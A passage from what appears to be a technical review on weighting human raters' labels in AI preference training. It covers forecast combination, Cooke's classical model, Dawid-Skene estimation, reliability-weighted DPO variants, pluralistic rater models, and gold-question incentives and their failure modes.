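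A plain average can be more accurate than a weighted one when the weights have to be estimated. For example, two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances (average squared errors) of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so even knowing the forecasters' accuracy perfectly reduces the variance by only 4%. If the estimated weights are typically off by more than 10 percentage points, they do worse than equal weights. If the errors follow a bell curve, the developer would need about 23 past forecasts from each person to estimate weights that do as well as equal ones.

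Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave essentially this explanation in 2009. As *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises it, when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them can do more harm than good. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that the world may change, so weights fitted to the past no longer suit the present. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that weights must differ greatly before the resulting forecasts differ measurably in accuracy, because errors in the forecasts themselves can be much larger than the effect of the weights.

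Weighting votes also may not help when raters have similar accuracies. If five raters have accuracies of 75%, 70%, 70%, 65% and 65%, any three of them outweigh the other two under the optimal weights, so the weighted vote always matches a simple majority. The original panel benefits from weighting because one rater is much more accurate than the rest.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights towards equality. This protects against bad estimates, but too much shrinkage also discards useful information from good ones. Berend and Kontorovich's formula shrinks the weights if the imaginary answers describe an average rater. Suppose the strong rater gets 16 of 20 gold questions right and each of the others gets 12. Adding seven imaginary correct answers and three wrong ones to each rater's record changes the weights to 1.19 and 0.55, and the panel still follows the optimal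 rule. If the developer doubles the imaginary answers to 14 and 6, the weights become 1.10 and 0.62. The strong rater then has less than twice the weight of each of the others, so the panel is back to an equal vote.

Another remedy is to select a small group of good raters and weight them equally. The developer then only has to estimate who belongs in the group. But luck affects selection too. If 100 raters are all right 70% of the time, three or four of them will get at least 18 out of 20 gold questions right. Testing the chosen raters again on new questions would expose most of these flukes.

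### Cooke's classical model

The longest-running field test of performance weights comes from risk analysis. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed the classical model, a way of combining experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts also do this for typically about ten gold questions from their field.

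The analyst gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy, C, is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were correct would do at least this badly through bad luck. Informativeness, I, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Expert e then gets a weight proportional to

$$w_e=\begin{cases}C_e\times I_e & \text{if } C_e\ge\alpha\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α is a cutoff that the analyst usually chooses to make the combined forecast score as well as possible. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

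These weights can be extremely uneven. If an expert is well calibrated, the range between their 5% and 95% values misses the truth one time in ten on average. Such an expert has a 7% chance of missing at least three times in ten, but only about a one in 110,000 chance of missing at least seven times. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the most commonly used version of the method gave the same result as following the single best expert.

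To see whether the weights work on new questions, Colson and Cooke set them using 80% of the gold questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

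These comparisons score each combination by the product of its accuracy and informativeness, the same quantity that determines the performance weights. Equal weights did better on accuracy alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights (a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5). Performance weights won because they produced narrower ranges, which are useful to somebody planning sea defences but don't show that the forecasts were right more often.

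The results for single best guesses are closer to what a developer would want from raters. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging middle estimates typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as combining distributions with performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights did. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights, and most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those.

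Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, cites a wider gap from the same data, with an average error of 3.8 times the true value for equal weights and 2.2 times for performance weights. But a few very large errors can dominate these averages. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, uses simulated data to show that such averages may never stabilize, no matter how many forecasts they include. The 13% figure is less sensitive to extreme values and is probably the better guide.

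Critics have questioned the method's advantage on new questions. Robert Clemen removed one gold question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In their example, a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. They deserve equal weights, but removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. The example depends on heads and tails coming out exactly even, so it is hard to say how large the bias is in real studies.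 It also supports the critics' concern, because removing a single question changes the weights so much.

Real weights can be just as unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 gold questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one group, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues tried using shrinkage to reduce this instability in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation* (2023). Two datasets had enough gold questions for a proper test. Shrinkage made almost no difference to accuracy in one and lowered it in the other. In 49 smaller studies, shrunken weights based on samples of seven questions performed about as well as ordinary weights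 based on the full set, usually ten, but this is weak evidence because the comparison had no separate test questions.

The evidence that experts differ in accuracy is much clearer. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each simulated expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If differences between experts were only luck, shuffling should not have changed the pattern of scores. But the real panel's average accuracy was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 of 49 studies, and the very low scores in particular were hard to reproduce by chance. This supports giving the worst experts little or no weight, but it does not show that ten questions are enough to rank the good ones.

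### Weighting by track record in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can build longer records, because the same people answer many questions about world events and the outcomes are known within months. The best-known case is the Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving the other 98% a weight of zero.

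The project also used graded weights. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes its best algorithm, which gave more weight to people who had good track records and to those who updated their forecasts often. The algorithm then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If three forecasters each have independent evidence that makes an event 70% likely, the average of their forecasts is 70%, but adding up their log-odds gives 93%. If all three have read the same article, 70% is correct. The algorithm therefore adjusted the forecast according to how diverse the group was.

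The best superforecaster teams beat the combined forecast of all participants by about 10%. Weighting does not account for all of this advantage, since the superforecasters also worked in teams and shared information, and the algorithm made forecasts more extreme as well as weighting them. The combined forecast of ordinary participants was also fairly good. *Forecasting Platforms* reports that the project's teams outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, but that result also reflects the combined effect of these methods.

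Even so, results from tournaments and the classical model both support finding a few good people over recruiting many more average ones. In Cooke's 2025 analysis of 40 panels, larger panels tended to have larger average errors, and his advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". With equal votes, it takes seventeen independent raters who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 80% of the time. But finding that rater requires questions with known answers, and for much of what AI systems write, developers have only the raters' own votes to judge them by.

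## Inferring reliability from agreement among raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when several clinicians assess the same patients, their assessments differ, and nobody learns the true answer. If raters make their mistakes independently, the ones who agree most with the others are probably the most accurate.

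The Dawid-Skene model has two sets of unknowns. Every question has a hidden true label, and every rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each possible true label. A rater who checks whether summaries are accurate might have this one:

| | Rater says "accurate" | Rater says "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 90% | 10% |
| Summary is inaccurate | 40% | 60% |

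This rater is lenient, so their "inaccurate" is stronger evidence than their "accurate". A rater who ticks "accurate" every time has the same numbers in both rows, so their votes have no effect on the result.

If the developer knew the true labels, filling in the matrices would only take counting. If the developer knew the matrices, the probable labels would follow from the same odds calculation that produces log-odds weights. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

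1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Fill in each rater's matrix by comparing their answers with the guessed labels.
3. Use the matrices to work out the probability of each label on each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, letting a question that is 70% likely to be a yes count as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.

In symbols, let y_ij be rater j's answer to question i, π_t the share of questions whose true label is t, and C⁽ʲ⁾_tk the probability that rater j answers k when the truth is t. Step 3 calculates γ_it, the probability that question i has label t, and step 2 updates the matrices:

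$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s}\pi_{s}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}\qquad\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}}$$

The share π_t becomes the average of γ_it over all questions. No round lowers the probability of the observed votes under the model, but the procedure can settle on a local maximum rather than the best solution overall.

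### One round on ten summaries

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, study a simpler version in which each rater has a single accuracy and both answers are equally likely. Suppose five raters say whether each of ten summaries is accurate:

| Number of summaries | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Probability of "yes" after one round |
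|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 99.6% |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | 1.8% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 98.2% |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | 1.8% |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 96.0% |

If we treat the majority's answers as correct for now, A and B are each right on nine summaries out of ten, and C, D and E are each right on six. The odds that a vote is right are then 9 to 1 for A and B, and 1.5 to 1 for the others. On the last summary, A and B vote yes and the others vote no, so the odds that yes is correct are 9 × 9 / 1.5³ = 24 to 1, and the method's answer is yes despite the majority vote.

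The next round recalculates the accuracies from these probabilities, giving 98.4% for A and B and 50.7% for the others. Further rounds push the estimates towards 100% and 50%. Gao and Zhou prevent any estimate from reaching 0% or 100%, because it would then never change again.

Raters A and B gave the same answer to all ten questions, so they look almost perfectly reliable, but two people copying the same chatbot would produce the same table of votes.

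Dawid and Skene call the EM algorithm a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates. The earlier panel, with one rater who is right 80% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, illustrates how slow it can be. Even with unlimited questions, the estimates after the first round are 76% and 70%. The gap is too small because each rater's own vote helps form the majority. By the fifth round the estimates are 74% and 62%, which is enough for the panel to follow the optimal rule, but getting close to the true values takes dozens more rounds.

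### What the method assumes

Inferring reliability from agreement depends mainly on two assumptions. Raters' mistakes must be independent once the true label is fixed, and each rater's error rates must be the same on every question. The model also fits the votes equally well if one swaps yes and no in all the inferred labels and calls every accurate rater inaccurate, and no amount of data removes this ambiguity. Gao and Zhou resolve it by assuming that the raters' average accuracy is above one half, which is better than chance.

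When these assumptions hold, the gain can be large. If ten raters are always right and ninety toss a coin, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. With enough questions, EM can identify the ten who keep agreeing with one another and give their answers almost all the weight. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd made up mostly of guessers in which a majority vote keeps making errors however large the crowd becomes, while the error of the Dawid-Skene method shrinks exponentially. They also warn that majority voting works better when the model's assumptions are wrong.

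### Weighting preference data

Huang and colleagues apply the method to preference training. Their raters prefer one of two answers or call a tie, so each confusion matrix has three rows and three columns. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries:

$$q_j=\tfrac13\left(C^{(j)}_{11}+C^{(j)}_{22}+C^{(j)}_{33}\right)$$

Random guessing scores 0.33. A rater who always spots the better answer but never calls a tie scores only 0.67, so a low score can come from avoiding ties as well as from carelessness.

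The method drops pairs that are most likely ties and takes the most probable winner for the rest. It then multiplies each pair's term in the DPO loss by a number that depends on how far the reliable raters agree. Let P be the share of total reliability behind the first answer, counting only raters who picked a side. The multiplier m is

$$m=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{1-H(P)}{\lambda}\right),\qquad H(P)=-P\log_2P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

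where H(P) is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ controls how sharply the multiplier changes. With λ = 1, suppose raters with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first answer and one with a score of 0.5 prefers the second. P is then 0.72 and the multiplier is 0.57. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, so it counts about one and a half times as much.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, which had 227 raters, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and with two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. They then measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A selection of the results shows how much the effect varied:

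| Data, model and training method | Benchmark | Win rate without weighting | Win rate with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama, DPO | Arena-Hard | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1% | 85.4% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, SimPO | Arena-Hard | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen, IPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.6% | 40.0% |

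The win rate rose in 32 of the 36 comparisons and fell in four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, which seems unusually sensitive to bad labels. The 20-point gain in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any of this training. The training run still went badly with weighting, though much less badly than without it.

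It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which raters are reliable. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the inferred labels without the loss multiplier gave 45.4% on Arena-Hard. The multiplier without the reliability estimates gave 42.5%, which is worse than ordinary DPO. So the main benefit comes from the labels, and the biggest change in them is the increase in ties, which the method discards. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about gave 45.2%, about half of the full gain, without estimating anyone's reliability.

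The HelpSteer2 results raise the same doubt. That dataset doesn't record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated the first rating on every pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. They note that the six positions differ systematically, for example in how high the scores are. But several people may have filled each position, so an improvement on this data is weak evidence that the method finds reliable people.

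On MultiPref, where the rater identities are real, most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 came mainly from raters who had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who dropped everyone below 0.4 would mostly be dropping newcomers. Starting each rater with imaginary average answers, as with gold questions, would reduce this problem.

### Using the model in training as a judge

Dawid-Skene compares raters with one another, so it needs several votes on at least some questions. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get round this by comparing each vote with the opinion of the model they are training. If the model gives probability p to the rater's choice being the better answer, and η is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

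$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

For a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.8, w is 0.63 if the model gives their choice a 30% chance and 0.31 if the chance is 10%. Training then pushes the model towards the rater's choice with weight w and towards the other answer with weight 1 − w, so a label with w below 0.5 favours the answer the rater rejected. The rater's estimated reliability moves towards the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

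On MultiPref, this raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Huang and colleagues reported a smaller gain of 2.8 points for Llama on the same data, though the two teams' training runs differed in other ways.

The best-known result for RE-PO is a seven-point gain for Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%, using a dataset with no rater identities. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of a single imaginary rater, so the result shows the value of spotting doubtful labels but is not evidence about weighting raters. The gain also depends on the initial reliability they assumed, which was 0.9. Starting from 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, less than half the improvement.

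Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure, RE-PO, finds each rater's true reliability if the model's own preferences are perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the true ones. When they added known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, the estimates closely followed the true noise level. But a real model needs training because its preferences are not yet right, and they acknowledge that a model that starts out badly mistaken may put high confidence in wrong labels. A rater's most useful labels are often the ones that correct the model, and RE-PO is most likely to treat those as errors.

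### Reversing a rater's labels

RE-PO reverses individual labels. Another approach lets the developer reverse a rater's whole record. A common way to add a rater to the Bradley-Terry formula, described in a 2026 statistical review that shares its title with the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to multiply the score difference by a reliability parameter. At zero, the rater's picks are coin tosses, and at high values they nearly always pick the answer with the higher score. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow this parameter to be negative. If rater k compares two options with true scores R₁ and R₂, the probability of choosing the first is

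$$P_k(1\succ2)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k(R_1-R_2)\big)$$

The method learns the options' scores and each rater's reliability, α, together, and no two raters have to judge the same pair. A saboteur who always picks the worse option gets a negative α, so training treats each of their votes as a vote for the other option.

This model has the same ambiguity as Dawid-Skene. Reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well if the adversary is honest and everyone else is lying. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and all scores at zero, so that the first training step follows the majority of raters. In simulations, the learned scores pointed in the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and in the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and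 three adversaries. They call this a "majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". A poor starting point can cause failure even with an honest majority. When the scores began at large random values, only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary produced scores that pointed in the right direction.

The adversary also has to be consistent. The method merely reduced the influence of simulated raters who reversed their votes a quarter or half of the time. Hosseini and colleagues have so far tested it only on simulated raters and simulated robots. Real saboteurs could change their behaviour, a risk that also applies to negative log-odds weights.

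### When most raters share a mistake

All of these methods start from the majority's view or the model's, rather than from the truth. If most raters make the same mistake, the methods treat it as correct and penalise the raters who avoid it.

Suppose five raters check 100 medical answers. All five are right on 80 of them. Each of the other 20 contains a plausible falsehood about drug interactions, which fools four of the raters but not the fifth, a specialist. The four are therefore 80% accurate and the specialist is 100% accurate. EM starts from the majority vote, so it estimates 100% for the four and 80% for the specialist. It then stops, because these estimates already account for every vote.

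A better search wouldn't help, because under the model the wrong explanation is about 10⁶⁵ times more likely than the right one. The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so the right explanation requires the four raters to have made the same 20 mistakes by coincidence. More questions of the same kind would only increase the ratio. Raters who collude can produce this pattern deliberately, and agreement alone cannot show which camp is honest.

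A simple majority vote would overrule the specialist on these 20 answers but still count their vote fully on every other question. Inferred weights also reduce the specialist's influence on those other questions, including ones where the other four raters are evenly split.

### Disagreement that is not error

Some questions have no single true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a finding that conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. More careful rating would not remove that difference. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one hidden label for everyone, so it treats the difference as error by the smaller group. If a fifth of the raters in a large panel see 30% of the questions differently, and everyone answers with complete care, the model would estimate the majority's accuracy at nearly 100% and the minority's at about 70%. The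 minority would then lose influence even over questions on which both groups apply the same standard.

Ivey and colleagues measured this with 150 simulated raters, split into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. They compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote and three other standard methods. All five recovered the majority's labels well but became less accurate on the minority's as the share of divisive questions grew.

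Real data show a related problem. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still included answers from known spammers, people the organisers had caught answering without doing the task properly. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the job. The researchers scored the raters with three common methods that use only the answers, removed the lowest scorers, and checked whether they were the known spammers.

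On the workers' survey, no method classified people better than trusting everyone. On the harmful-language data, two of the three methods did slightly better than trusting everyone when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best when they removed the lowest 2 to 4%. Every method moved the average rating further from the honest raters' average once it removed more than about 5% of raters.

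Methods that infer reliability from agreement are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. On subjective questions, a filter based on agreement can keep a lazy rater who always clicks the most common answer and remove an honest rater with unusual views, because the lazy rater agrees with others more often.

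### Judging raters by their own consistency

One way to stop penalising dissent is to compare raters with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A rater sees the same item again later, the same item in different words, the same two answers in the opposite order, and different items that raise the same issue. The first three scores are the share of repeats on which the rater gives the same answer, or a score within, say, 15 points. The fourth is a correlation. The developer combines the four scores into one, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest, and multiplies the rater's loss by the result:

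$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_a \text{Reliability}_a\times\mathcal{L}_a$$

where 𝓛ₐ is the loss on rater a's labels. The specialist would now keep full weight, and so would a careful member of a minority. But the four raters who believed the falsehood would probably believe it again the next day, so they would keep full weight too and still outvote the specialist. Consistency also doesn't require effort. Someone who always prefers the longer answer passes all three repeat checks without reading anything.

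As Ghafouri and colleagues recognise, these checks also cannot detect raters who apply a different criterion consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, both may be perfectly consistent. The checks also cost money, because each repeated item takes a judgment that the developer could have used on a new one.

Weighting by consistency can also shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged about 13 points out of 100 lower than those of the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that treating all raters alike makes the result too permissive. However, they measure consistency here by comparing how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, rather than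 by using repeated items. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent, while one who marks the whole theme as harmful would look reliable.

Many raters are inconsistent, not just a few bad ones. In PRISM, the median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the closely matched pairs they rated. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled inconsistency in PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it. Of the variance that remained, the theme accounted for about half and the individual rater for about 11%. A single consistency weight per person would therefore miss most of the variation.

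### Separate weights for topics and groups

If reliability varies with the subject, the developer could give each rater a separate weight for each topic. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a Bradley-Terry model with a reliability parameter for each rater in each category of question. The method also chooses which rater to ask about which question, so a nurse could answer most of the medical questions and a programmer most of the coding questions.

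The drawback is that each estimate then rests on fewer answers. Even if the developer knew the correct answers, an accuracy estimate based on 100 answers from a rater who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Splitting those answers evenly over ten topics raises the standard error to nearly 13 points on each topic. Someone also has to decide where to divide the topics. And if the developer infers reliability from agreement, separate weights can worsen the effect of shared mistakes. In the example of the 100 medical answers, the specialist disagrees with the majority on all 20 answers about drug interactions. The specialist's estimated accuracy on the topic they know best would be zero, and a method that reverses labels would turn their correct answers into wrong ones.

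Ivey and colleagues' own model, NUTMEG, addresses differences in values by giving each group of raters its own hidden label on every question. It assumes that a rater who is paying attention gives their group's label and otherwise answers out of habit. If rater j pays attention with probability θⱼ, the chance of answer a on question i is

$$P(a)=\theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[a=T_{ik}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

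where T_ik is the label of group k, to which the rater belongs, and ξⱼ(a) is how often the rater gives answer a when not paying attention. Raters no longer lose credit for disagreeing with another group. In the simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of θ had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. For MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid-Skene that assumes a single truth, the correlation was 0.58. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels without noticeably harming accuracy on the majority's.

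Accuracy on the minority's labels was still lower, mainly because there were fewer of them. The minority made up a fifth of the raters and each question had five votes, so about a third of questions would have had no minority vote. For those, NUTMEG can estimate the group's view from questions on which the other group gave the same label, but Ivey and colleagues admit that this treats the groups' labels as independent when they often aren't. The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group, and most people belong to several. The model still assumes a single truth within each group, so it treats a dissenting member of the minority just as Dawid-Skene treats the whole minority.

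A company that trains one model has to decide how to combine different groups' views, even if it has estimated each view perfectly. The statistical review treats this decision as the central difficulty, ahead of fitting richer models. The company could aim for an average over everyone, the view of one group, a separate result for each user, or a compromise that no group finds too bad, but it cannot choose among these targets by measuring reliability.

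Narrower questions avoid some of these problems. Coyne describes how DeepMind asked raters in 2022 whether a reply broke a particular rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice. People disagree much less about this than about which reply is better overall, so it is more reasonable to assume a single hidden label. The developer can also settle the answers to some of these questions in advance and use them to test raters directly.

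## Test questions and proper scoring rules

A developer can measure a rater's reliability directly by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the rater's ordinary work. Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on such questions. Unlike agreement with other raters, a gold score can show that the specialist is right about drug interactions and the other four are wrong, provided that some of the gold questions test that mistake.

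Organisers can get gold answers by writing items with an obvious right answer or by asking experts. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, used both methods. The researchers planted answers written to deserve low ratings, and removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark them down. They also collected three expert ratings for some ordinary items and accepted any rating from the lowest to the highest. This is fair to raters but lenient, because if the experts rate an answer 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, a rater who clicks 3 on every item will pass that one.

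*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a common rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. A rater who labels 400 items would answer 20 gold questions. If passing requires 14 correct answers, about 6% of raters who guess by coin toss would pass, and about 9% of raters who are right 80% of the time would fail. Twenty questions are therefore enough to catch most guessers but too few to rank the good raters.

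### Paying for effort

Accuracy depends partly on how hard a rater chooses to work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful work but cannot observe effort. The rater (the agent) chooses an effort level θ, which in one version of the model is the share of questions they read carefully. They answer the rest by tossing a coin. The company estimates θ from n gold questions and pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The rater knows the rules and chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against work.

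Lengthening a test quickly makes it almost perfectly reliable if raters' effort stays fixed, but it also lets them put in less effort. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a rater reads four questions in five, which makes them 90% accurate on questions with clear answers. They fail a 20-question test 4.3% of the time and a 100-question test only 0.08% of the time. A rater who knows this can read fewer questions on the longer test, let their accuracy fall to 86%, and still fail less often than they did on the shorter one.

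To keep effort at the level it wants, the company has to set the test so that passing stays somewhat uncertain. Raters who dislike risk want extra pay for that uncertainty. (In theory, a single gold question would be enough for raters who don't mind risk.) Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the company's result and the one it would get if it could dictate effort shrinks in proportion to

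$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

and that no scheme of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. If the gap follows this formula exactly, going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts it by 58%. Cutting it by 90% takes about 1,140 questions.

Liu and colleagues give two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answers should be certain, because a careful rater may fail a question on which reasonable people differ, and the questions should look like the rest of the work. To find such questions in preference data, they select the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most extreme predictions. Some gold answers could still be wrong, and if one in ten is, a rater who never makes a mistake fails a two-question test 19% of the time.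 Liu and colleagues suggest that experts check the selection.

They then recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. Each rater compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 raters the gold questions looked like the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included a sentence saying that this was an attention check and which answer to select. The table gives accuracy on the seven ordinary questions:

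| Type of gold question | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed either test did better work than those who failed it. The hidden questions appear to separate good raters from bad ones more sharply, but the gap is only 4.1 points wider than for the other test. With so few raters, the standard error of that difference is about five points or more, so it could easily be chance. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it can't show that the bonus made anyone work harder.

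### How gold questions fail

A gold score is only useful if raters treat gold questions like any others. Suppose a rater recognises all 20 gold questions, answers them perfectly and guesses on everything else. Berend and Kontorovich's formula, which adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to the record, gives this rater a weight of 3.04. Two honest raters who each got 16 right have a combined weight of 2.45, so the guesser outvotes both.

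Raters can recognise gold questions because organisers reuse a small set of them. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets raters pool what they have seen and flags the likely gold questions. It works even if the organiser randomises the questions or generates them with a program. When real raters used it, they spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Raters with a stronger motive to cheat might behave differently.

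Some organisers tell raters which questions are tests. In experiments on tasks such as outlining objects in images, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that these visible tests maintained quality better when raters took them both at the start and regularly afterwards, and that warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible tests can teach raters the standard and remind them that someone is checking. They are a poor basis for weights, however, because raters know which questions are tests and can try harder on them.

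Easy test questions also reveal little about how well raters handle hard tasks. *How Many Workers to Ask* (2014) found that good raters did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks but hardly any better on easier ones. This makes Liu and colleagues' two criteria difficult to satisfy together, because the pairs on which a reward model is most certain will tend to be the easiest and therefore not typical of the work. Even Liu and colleagues' ordinary questions were fairly clear-cut, because they used only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded choice more than a 90% chance.

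A chatbot can also pass an easy test. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on human ratings and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the raters passed, but the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both did. A rater who pasted every question into one of these models would have looked more reliable than most of the people who did the work themselves.

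The organiser also needs to know the answers, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has none. A gold answer to a question of taste records only its writer's taste, and Coyne lists whether to drop raters for too many unexpected answers among the choices developers have to justify. Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing attention instead of taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset meant to capture how preferences differ between people. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the raters' training, and the researchers removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks. They also asked raters to explain their choices in writing. Such checks remove careless people without penalising unusual views, but they don't measure anyone's judgment. And for some questions put to the most capable models, no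 available expert can supply an answer to test raters against.

### Random audits

The organiser can wait until a rater has finished and then ask a trusted expert to judge a random sample of the same items, instead of preparing answers in advance. The audited items are ordinary work, so raters have no test questions to recognise or share.

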